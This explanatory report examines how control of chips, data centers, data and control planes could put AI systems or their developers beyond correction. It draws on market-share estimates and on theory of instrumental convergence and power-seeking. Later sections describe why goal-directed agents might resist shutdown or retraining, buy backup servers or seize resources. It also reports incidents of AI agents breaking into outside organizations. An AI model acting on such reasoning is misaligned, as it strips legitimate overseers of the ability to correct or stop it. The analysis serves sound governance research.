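# How control of compute, data and infrastructure could put an AI system or its builders beyond correction

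## What correction capacity and de facto sovereignty mean

AI systems run on chips, data centers, electricity and networks, and on the data and software that make these useful. Whoever controls enough of this infrastructure might keep an AI system running against the wishes of courts, regulators or the public. Researchers in AI governance discuss this danger under several names, including "power concentration" and "loss of control". Two concepts help clarify the discussion. Correction capacity is the practical ability of people with legitimate authority to observe, restrict, change and stop an AI system, and to keep it stopped. De facto sovereignty is having the final say over some domain in practice, because no one else can overrule the holder, whatever formal powers others have.

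Suppose a regulator orders a company to switch a model off. The regulator can't do this itself, so it sends a letter to the provider, where a lawyer reads it, a manager decides to comply and an engineer logs in. The login works only if the identity system recognizes the engineer's account and gives it the right permission. The engineer's command then goes to the control plane, the software that controls which programs run on a data center's machines and who may start or stop them. Those machines may belong to another company, with its own staff and login system. Someone also has to confirm that every copy has stopped, and check again later, because data centers routinely use software that restarts programs that have stopped.

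The European Commission has held roughly this kind of power since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act's rules on models became enforceable, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall over specific incidents.

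The legal wording, published by the AI Act Service Desk as *Article 93*, is more modest. The Commission "may request providers to" restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, and may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Commission therefore relies on the provider to act. The measures also concern supply, so a developer could take a model off the European market and still run it on its own machines. Staffing is another concern, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

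### The parts of correction capacity

The definition lists five abilities because each can fail separately. Observing a system means knowing what it is doing, on which machines, and in how many copies. Restricting it means narrowing what it may do or who may use it, for example by cutting its internet access. Changing it means retraining it or giving it different standing instructions. Stopping it means ending the running copies, and keeping it stopped means preventing any copy from starting again elsewhere. For example, a regulator with excellent reports about a model might have no means of stopping it, or a company might not know that it should stop a model, even though it could do so in seconds.

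*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), a theoretical paper about how lawful authorities could lose control of AI infrastructure, gives a similar list of control functions: observe, allocate, restrict, terminate and recover. Allocation, the decision about which work gets the machines, is a useful addition. The paper has no separate function for changing a system. It covers staying stopped by requiring the effect of every function to last through a follow-up period that the authority fixes beforehand.

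The authority also has to state which functions it considers indispensable for each class of AI work, the deadline for carrying them out, the combinations of failures under which they must still work, and what evidence will count as proof. An hour may be far too long to correct a model that is attacking a hospital's network, while a month may be soon enough for one that gives poor tax advice. Probably few regulators could specify all this today, but doing so turns "we are in control" into a claim that someone can test. Sahoo and Shenk also ask for an independent path, a way to carry out the intervention that the party being corrected cannot block.

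Several groups have a right to correct an AI system. Users can refuse a product, report what it does or switch to a competitor. The developer can retrain the model, limit it or shut it down. Courts can order any of these and punish refusal, regulators can inspect and demand changes, and voters can replace the people who write the rules, though slowly. Only the developer and whoever owns the machines have direct control of the system. Everyone else has to act through them, so for most of the people with a right to correct the system, correction capacity depends on the compliance of a few firms.

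These groups will sometimes disagree, and then "humans are in control" is too vague to be useful because it doesn't specify which humans. Sahoo and Shenk address this by including the authorized people in the specification. A developer that retrains its model to get around a court's ruling has shown that it controls the model, but not that there is correction capacity in the sense meant here.

### Sovereignty in law and in practice

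Political theorists usually define sovereignty as a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives its core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory" and distinguishes authority from coercive power, the ability to make someone do what they would otherwise not do. Authority is a right to command and be obeyed, and it must come from a source that people mutually acknowledge, nowadays nearly always a body of law. Sovereignty can also be limited in scope, as in the many EU member states that are sovereign over defense but not over their currency.

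The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, sets out four things that people use the word "sovereignty" to mean. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, match each meaning with something that governments now pursue in AI policy.

| Kind of sovereignty | Krasner's meaning | AI policy that Yew and colleagues connect with it |
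|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | The ability to control movement across borders | Keeping residents' data inside the country |
| Domestic | An accepted authority structure within the state, and the control officials actually have | Control over data and infrastructure; economic security |
| Westphalian | The exclusion of outside authorities | National language models, so that foreign ones do not settle local questions |
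| International legal | Recognition by other states | Alliances and shared guides, such as one that Singapore and Rwanda developed for small states |

In his earlier book, *Sovereignty*, Krasner used the name "Westphalian" for a state's right to exclude external authority. In the 2001 essay he changed it to "Vattelian", after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, because the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 had almost nothing to do with the principle. Most writers have kept the older name.

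Krasner's main finding is that a state can have some of these kinds of sovereignty and lack others. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its borders, yet its Westphalian sovereignty could survive as long as no outsider tried to shape its domestic authority structures. The eastern European states of the Cold War had full international recognition while the Soviet Union penetrated their domestic institutions. Zaire in the 1990s kept its recognition without effective government at home. The outsider does not have to be a state. In the nineteenth century, committees of bondholders regulated financial activities in some Balkan countries, which is perhaps the closest parallel in Krasner's essay to a technology company with some control over a government's computers.

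The control half of domestic sovereignty matters most for AI. A government might keep its recognition abroad and every legal power over the data centers on its soil, yet be unable to stop a program running in one of them. "De facto" distinguishes actual control from the legal right to it. The phrase "de facto sovereignty" does stretch the word "sovereignty", and it is close to a contradiction for anyone who defines sovereignty strictly as a right.

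De facto sovereignty, as used here, also differs from the more familiar idea of de facto authority because it doesn't depend on anyone believing that the holder has a right to its power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political philosophers call a state a de facto authority when people generally obey its commands because many of them, or at least its officials, believe it has the right to give them. A company that nobody could stop from running a model would have the final say, even if everyone, including its own staff, agreed that it had no right to keep the model running.

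Power would be a plainer term than de facto sovereignty. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favors even when others resist. But power comes in degrees, and many firms have a good deal of it yet regularly lose in court. De facto sovereignty is a threshold, and a holder can cross it in one domain alone. For example, a company could have the final say over whether a certain model runs but no say over policing.

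Whether a state can overrule a holder depends on how soon it must do so and how much harm it would cause. Given enough time, a government can usually send police to the data center or cut the power lines, which supports the objection that nobody short of a rival army crosses the threshold. The objection is weaker when an order must take effect within an hour, or when cutting the power would also shut down a hospital. A claim of de facto sovereignty is therefore hard to assess if it specifies neither the time available nor the harm involved.

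Two other common uses of "sovereign" can cause confusion. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for one type of advanced AI. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own in the world, towards objectives that may be broad and long-range. Grace points out that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign. Bostrom's term describes how an AI works, not whether anyone can overrule it. An AI office worker could be fully correctable, and a company that no one can overrule might use only genies.

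Companies sell "sovereign" clouds, data centers and language models to governments. Yew and colleagues worry that this lets the sellers define sovereignty, and they compare it to the concessions that gave American and British companies exclusive rights to oil-producing land in the Middle East. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came for a resource in the ground, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. Still, a government that buys a sovereign cloud may get little more than storage within its borders. Whether it also has final control depends on who can change the system or switch it off.

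### The layers of infrastructure

Control over AI can sit at any of several layers.

- Chips, mostly specialized processors called accelerators, do the arithmetic that trains and runs a model, and the processing power they supply is known as compute.
- Data centers house the chips by the thousand with their cooling and staff, and a few companies called hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own very large fleets of them.
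- Electricity comes from the grid or from a plant on the site, and cutting it stops every program in the building, wanted or not.
- Networks carry users' requests to the model and its answers back, along with the commands of anyone who manages the machines from a distance.
- The control plane starts and stops programs, and relies on an identity system to check who is giving the command.
- Data means both the material on which a developer trains a model and the records that a business or public agency cannot work without.
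- Payments pay for all the rest, so a bank that refuses a customer can starve an AI service without touching a machine.
- Public services such as hospitals and tax offices increasingly run on top of these layers, and anyone who thinks of switching a lower layer off has to think of them too.

Sahoo and Shenk describe a similar stack, with the legal processes for suspending AI work as a separate layer. They argue that sovereignty over AI infrastructure depends on how the whole stack operates, not only on who owns the chips. A ministry could own every processor in a building and still be unable to decide what runs there, because a contractor operates the control plane.

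For the same reason, market share is a poor guide to who has the final say. Concentration means a few holders own most of a resource. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, by Stead and Hobbs's figures. Monopoly here means one holder controls something others need and cannot replace in time. Given a few months, any two of three large cloud companies might be able to replace the third. A small firm that runs the only login system for a power grid may have a tiny market share and still be impossible to replace within a day. That firm sits at a chokepoint, a place in a supply chain or network where one party can cut off everyone downstream.

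Concentration helps correction up to a point, since a regulator can watch a handful of large, identifiable providers more easily than ten thousand small ones. Sahoo and Shenk argue that concentration helps make compute governable but also makes control over it worth acquiring. In their account, concentration and loss of control can each occur without the other.

### The system and the people who run it

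Either an AI system or the people who run it could end up with the final say. Writers tend to concentrate on one of these risks. Stead and Hobbs are mainly concerned with people, such as a head of state or a company's leaders, who gain power through AI. Work on loss of control is about whether humans in general can still correct the machine. Readers can easily mistake reassuring evidence about one risk for evidence about both.

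A model might follow its company's every instruction, including instructions to stop or accept retraining. An engineer worried about runaway AI would call this success. But if the company defies a court, the model's obedience doesn't help the court, and it probably makes the company's defiance more effective, because no part of the system will refuse the company's orders. The public has then lost control of both the model and the company, even though the company still fully controls the model. Sahoo and Shenk make the same distinction: a group of AI agents can stay fully controllable by a provider after the lawful authority has lost control of them.

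The reverse also happens. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into outside organizations, and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that gets out of its testing environment. In such a case the developer has lost some control over its system, but the state may have as much control over the developer as before, apart from that legal doubt.

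If executives approve whatever an AI recommends because they can no longer judge its work, it is hard to tell from outside who is in charge. The executives are still in charge if an instruction from them that conflicted with the AI's plans would take effect. Otherwise, their authority is only formal.

Correction capacity can also be lost without passing to anyone else. Two automated systems with sensible but conflicting rules might together keep a program running that everybody wants stopped, so an authority that cannot stop a system should not assume that an opponent is responsible. Sahoo and Shenk accordingly use "capture" for a condition of the infrastructure, whether or not anyone intended it.

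If there is a holder, human or AI, it could have got beyond correction by one or more of three routes.

- The holder no longer needs other people, because AI does the work of the employees, soldiers and officials whose refusal used to set a limit.
- Other people need the holder, because so much depends on its systems that switching them off would do more damage than the authorities are willing to accept.
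- The holder operates the means of intervention, so that an order to stop has to pass through the logins, records and control planes of the very party it is meant to stop.

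## Who controls the chips, data centers and data that AI needs

No government publishes a register of the world's AI chips, so researchers have to estimate who owns them. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

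### How Epoch estimates who owns the chips

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations a chip can do per second compared with the H100, a data center chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. It counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. At the end of 2025, Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The world total was roughly 20 million. On these figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 55%, less than the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs give for the same three companies.

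H100-equivalents are a crude unit, because two chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory and software stability. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training models. The imprecision matters most for Google, because TPUs, the chips it designs itself, make up almost 4 million (Epoch's interval is 3.1 to 4.5 million) of its 5 million H100-equivalents.

Chip sellers rarely disclose how much each customer bought. To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statement to investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch's researchers divide that half among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, then check the result against each company's capital spending. For example, giving Meta a constant 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue implied that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's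 spending during 2025, which is hard to believe during an AI building boom, so they raised Meta's share to about 13%. They also account for big buyers' discounts. A simulation that varies the uncertain inputs then produces a range of estimates for each owner.

The broad picture is probably right, but differences of a few percentage points mean little. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

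China's share is especially uncertain. The 5% leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch separately estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. Adding the smuggled chips would put China's share between about 6.5% and 13%.

Epoch has also used customs records to estimate where chips end up, regardless of who owns them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Location affects who can correct an AI system because a government can send police only to machines on its own soil. The US government could therefore physically reach most of the world's AI chips, including many that foreign customers use.

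Today's shares of compute may not last long. The amount of new compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the latest year will make up about 60% of the total stock of compute. If a company stopped buying chips, its share would therefore shrink quickly, even if it kept all the chips it had.

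### Chip design and manufacture

Fewer companies design AI chips than own them. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold compute equal to 2.96 million H100 chips, about 65.5% of the total shipped by the five sellers in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google came second with the equivalent of 976,000, far ahead of AMD, Amazon and Huawei.

Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. According to Epoch AI, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the advanced silicon wafers for the leading AI chips and does most of the packaging that joins the silicon to its memory. The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the wafers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the supply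 chain is increasingly strained as spending on AI chips climbs into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Nvidia's customers have alternatives, such as Google's TPUs. Somala and You report in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled its shipments between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Google also rents TPUs to other companies, and Anthropic has committed to using up to a million of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). But TSMC makes the TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips, so a developer that switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on TSMC.

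A war or blockade around Taiwan would therefore hit nearly every AI developer, though not equally. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Carey estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply chain shocks as the United States.

### Measuring concentration at two layers

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

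The calculation below uses the holdings and shipments given above, with 20 million H100-equivalents as the world total for ownership.

| Layer | Company | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI compute, end of 2025 | Google | 25.0 | 625 |
| | Microsoft | 17.5 | 306 |
| | Amazon | 12.5 | 156 |
| | Meta | 11.3 | 127 |
| | Oracle | 5.0 | 25 |
| | **Five hyperscalers** | **71.3** | **1,239** |
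| Sellers of AI chips, last quarter of 2025 | Nvidia | 65.5 | 4,290 |
| | Google | 21.6 | 467 |
| | AMD | 5.0 | 25 |
| | Amazon | 4.9 | 24 |
| | Huawei | 2.9 | 9 |
| | **Five sellers** | **99.9** | **4,815** |

The ownership figure does not yet include the other 29% of compute. Epoch thinks the largest owner after the hyperscalers is probably CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, with a little over 4%. If none of the others is larger, this 29% adds at most about 120 points, so the ownership index is between 1,240 and 1,360.

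Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. Ownership of compute is about as concentrated as if seven or eight equal companies held all of it, and chip sales are about as concentrated as if there were two equal sellers. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. If TSMC makes the chips for every seller in the table except Huawei, it has about 97% of the output, which gives an index of around 9,400.

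By the definition used here, TSMC is close to a monopoly, but none of the hyperscalers is. If Microsoft turned a developer away, the developer could try several other owners, though fewer than the ownership index suggests, because Meta has no cloud business. A chip designer that TSMC turned away would have no comparable factory to go to for years.

### Who uses the compute

The companies that own the most compute are mostly not the ones that train the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get compute from their parent companies, which also need it for other things. The table shows estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

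| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

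Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The later figures in the table, which add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, are consistent with this. The developers' exact share depends on how long new chips wait before they go into service. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 and the five developers had 38% of them. If it is six months, 12 million were running and the share was about half. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, openly available models and older uses of AI, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

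The same article includes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch calls this a naïve illustration, and there are good reasons to doubt that the trend could last so long. Companies were already on course to spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers in 2026. Once the two developers used most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling only if that spending more than doubled every year.

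OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute is still rising fast. OpenAI's cloud bill was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's November data. The same data put Anthropic's growth at four times a year and OpenAI's at three.

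### The companies that rent it out

Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of AI chips and of computing in general. They had 63% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*. Amazon is the largest, but its share has slipped from a little over 32% in 2021 to just under 30%. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300* reports that the same three companies own more than half of the capacity in hyperscale data centers, and that 55% of that capacity is in the United States. Businesses have meanwhile moved computing out of their own buildings, and their on-site data centers fell from 56% of all data center capacity in 2018 to 32% by early 2026.

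Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show how tightly a rental contract can bind a developer. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* that the first public version, on October 26, 2026, listed $265.6 billion in fixed payments for computing. An amended version put the company's minimum payments to its three main cloud providers at about $276 billion, with $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and the rest for Microsoft. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the clouds deliver it.

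A further amendment on November 10 gave a much larger total of $900.9 billion for purchases and leases up to 2045, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is nearly twice the rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter.

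Anthropic's customers have made no commitment to match the billions it has committed to compute. They can leave at any time, so a slowdown in demand would squeeze the company's margins (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In August, however, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

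Some suppliers also invest in the AI companies they supply and compete with them. When Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Anthropic's co-founders keep a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes, so this does not let Amazon run the company. But Amazon owns machines that Anthropic cannot do without, and both Amazon and Google train their own models.

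### Data

Data holdings are much harder to measure than computing power, because there is no common unit like the H100-equivalent and companies seldom say what they have. Public text is the least exclusive kind of data, since anyone with enough storage can collect web pages, and the nonprofit Common Crawl gives away an enormous archive of them. Private records are far harder to get.

Google has people's searches, emails and viewing habits, Meta has their social networks and Amazon has their purchases. OpenAI, with around a billion users, has a large and growing store of conversations. Business records are mostly stored with the big cloud providers and in software from companies such as Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP. Governments hold tax, health and police records, but often on a contractor's system. Oracle, for example, supplies the electronic health records system that the US Department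 of Veterans Affairs is introducing in its hospitals.

A rival can't download this data, and privacy law or a customer's contract may forbid the holder from selling it. Even a stolen copy would soon be out of date. A search company learns from what people click on today, and a competitor would need the users themselves to get that information. Such data is valuable enough that about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 went to recommending posts and advertisements, according to outside estimates cited by Epoch AI.

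Whoever operates the system that holds official records can delay changes to them or cut off access, even if others have copies. A full copy of a country's land register, for example, is not the version that courts accept as proof of ownership. Encryption doesn't fully solve this. If a hospital encrypts its records and keeps the key, the cloud provider can't read them but can still block the hospital's access.

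Private data seems less important for training a leading model. Anthropic trains some of the most capable models without owning a search engine, a social network or a phone operating system. Developers can license data, pay experts to write it or generate it with other models. Control of data probably does more to make customers and governments dependent on a provider than to keep rival developers out.

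### Companies that own several layers

SpaceX is the clearest example of a company that has combined several layers. In early 2026 it took over xAI, which develops the Grok models and had already merged with the social network X. SpaceX now has a frontier AI developer, a large store of users' posts, its own data centers, the Starlink satellite network and the rockets that launch the satellites. Before the takeover, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used.

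SpaceX's Colossus 2, in the Memphis area, is the biggest AI data center in the world, and Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of its computing capacity, according to Cottier's report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Yet SpaceX still depends on others. It buys its chips from Nvidia, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, and in October 2026 it arranged a $40 billion lease of chips from the investment firm Apollo, as Linford reported. SpaceX can decide what runs on leased chips only within the terms of the lease.

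SpaceX also rents out much of its computing capacity. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under a contract that lasts until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. SpaceX, a direct competitor of Anthropic, could therefore take back all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, within three months.

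Google covers even more of the stack. It designs its own chips, has the largest stock of compute, runs a major cloud business and a frontier developer, and holds vast amounts of user data. But it still needs TSMC to make its chips. No company in these figures controls every layer, and most developers lack large parts of the stack. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants to set up its own data centers. Anthropic would then rely less on rented data centers, but it would still have to buy the chips.

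The effect of a supplier's refusal to serve a developer depends on what it supplies. A cloud provider could stop models that are already running, perhaps within minutes. If Nvidia or TSMC refused to supply a developer, its existing chips would go on working. But the world's compute is growing 2.5 times a year, so a developer that got no new chips for a year would lose 60% of its share of the total, which would probably end its time at the frontier. Suppliers also have strong reasons not to refuse, since Google alone expects at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic. Suppliers could constrain most developers, but they might use that power for their own commercial purposes and decline to use it when a regulator asks.

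## Why a goal-directed AI system might gather resources and avoid correction

An AI system might gather resources and protect itself even if nobody designed it to do either. Most goals are easier to reach with more compute, money and data, and a system that has stopped running can do nothing more for its goal. For these reasons, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that even an AI system with a harmless goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers took care to prevent it.

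*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) bases the argument on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that some instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests an urge, whereas people file their tax returns to avoid trouble.

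Bostrom considers survival a less fundamental instrumental goal for software than keeping its final goals. A program can copy itself, so losing one copy may hardly matter if others keep pursuing the same goal. But if someone retrains every copy to pursue a different goal, nothing is left to work on the original one. By this reasoning, an agent would have cause to resist retraining as well as shutdown. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

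### Long and short horizons

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of whatever it values in each period, and after each period there is a 10% chance that someone shuts it down for good. On average it will run for 1/0.1 = 10 periods, so it expects to earn 10 units. It can spend 2 units on resources, such as backup servers in another country, that cut the risk to 5%. It would then run for 20 periods on average and expect to earn 20 − 2 = 18 units. The agent should buy the servers, even though it places no value on survival itself.

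Now suppose the job ends after three periods whatever happens. Without the servers the agent expects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 units, and with them 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 = 2.85. It would give up 2 units to gain about 0.14, so it shouldn't buy the servers. The purchase is worthwhile only if the job lasts at least 12 periods.

The two agents have the same abilities, face the same risk and value the same thing, and differ only in their time horizon. An AI system that answers a question and stops therefore has much less reason to secure its own servers than one that runs a business indefinitely. The relevant horizon is how far ahead the agent's goal extends, not how long the program runs. An agent that runs for an hour but whose goal concerns next year's sales could still have a reason to leave something behind that continues its work.

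### Taking resources from places the agent does not care about

An agent that wants more resources might still leave people alone if it had no interest in them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) test this with a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The model divides the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the strategy with the highest total. Its resources determine what it can do in each region, and some actions produce more resources.

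The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every possible state of that region equally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that needs some resources at the start but eventually recovers them all and yields something new, much as solar panels give back the energy used to make them. They prove three results.

- If a region offers a cheap lunch that doesn't get in the way of the agent's other plans, at least one of its best strategies takes new resources from that region.
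- If those resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, all of its best strategies take resources from the region.
- The same holds for a region that the agent cares about a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than any difference the region's state could make to the agent.

For example, suppose the agent can achieve at most 100 units of value elsewhere without a region's resources and 120 with them. If the state of the region itself can never make a difference of more than 15 units to the agent, every best strategy involves taking the resources. If it could make a difference of 30, the theorem doesn't guarantee either outcome.

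Their toy example, the Bit Universe, shows what this could mean for whoever lives in the region. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it but yields a unit of energy, and then use that energy to turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If there are enough 0s left to change elsewhere, it burns all or all but one of the bits in a region it doesn't care about. If it does care about the region, it turns the bits there into 1s or burns them. In both cases, residents who wanted their bits left unchanged lose out.

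In this model, a powerful AI would trade with humans, as critics had suggested, but only while trade brought in more than force or other means would. A company's AI agent that depends on rented servers has a strong reason to pay its bills, but it might lose that reason if it could take over the data center. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also reject the suggestion that an AI would ignore the Earth because it could find plenty of energy in space. It could use both, they argue, so one would have to show that taking the Earth's resources would use up more than it gained.

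The theorems are simple, as their authors admit, and the conclusions depend mostly on the assumptions. They assume that the agent knows the consequences of everything it does and that having more resources never hurts it. In reality, a data center has guards, locks and an owner who may call the police, so trying to take one over carries risks. The model also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent.

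### Why most goals favor staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) address shutdown more directly in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing the next move, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They study what is optimal across many different sets of rewards instead of assuming one goal.

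They define the POWER of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, and R(s) is the reward for being in it. V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and a patient agent has a γ near 1. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent can't influence where it already is. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

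In the paper's main example, an agent stands at a fork with three exits. One leads to shutdown, which the agent can never leave, and the other two lead to rooms with different numbers of places where it can stay. The table gives the POWER of a state in each room when every reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Where the agent is | What it can do from there | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing | 1/2 |
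| Left room | Stay put, or keep alternating with a second state where it can't stay | About 0.58 for a very patient agent |
| Right room | Settle in whichever of two states is better | 2/3 |

After shutdown, the agent gets that state's random reward, which averages 1/2. In the right room, it can choose the larger of two such rewards, which averages 2/3.

The theorem doesn't depend on these particular random numbers. Whenever a set of rewards makes the left room better than the right, swapping the rewards between the two rooms' matching states makes the right room better. So across all the rearrangements of the rewards, the right room is better at least as often as the left. Shutdown is usually not the best choice for a similar reason. If a patient agent can end up either in shutdown or in one of three other states, and each of the four is equally likely to carry the highest reward, shutdown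 is best for one set of rewards in four. With 99 other states, it is best for one in a hundred. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on a "game over" screen, while a survivor can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore better under most rewards, including many unrelated to the game's score.

Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximize their long-run average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others.

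### What the power-seeking theorems leave out

The theorems support only part of the case for catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith splits that case into six premises about the world by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
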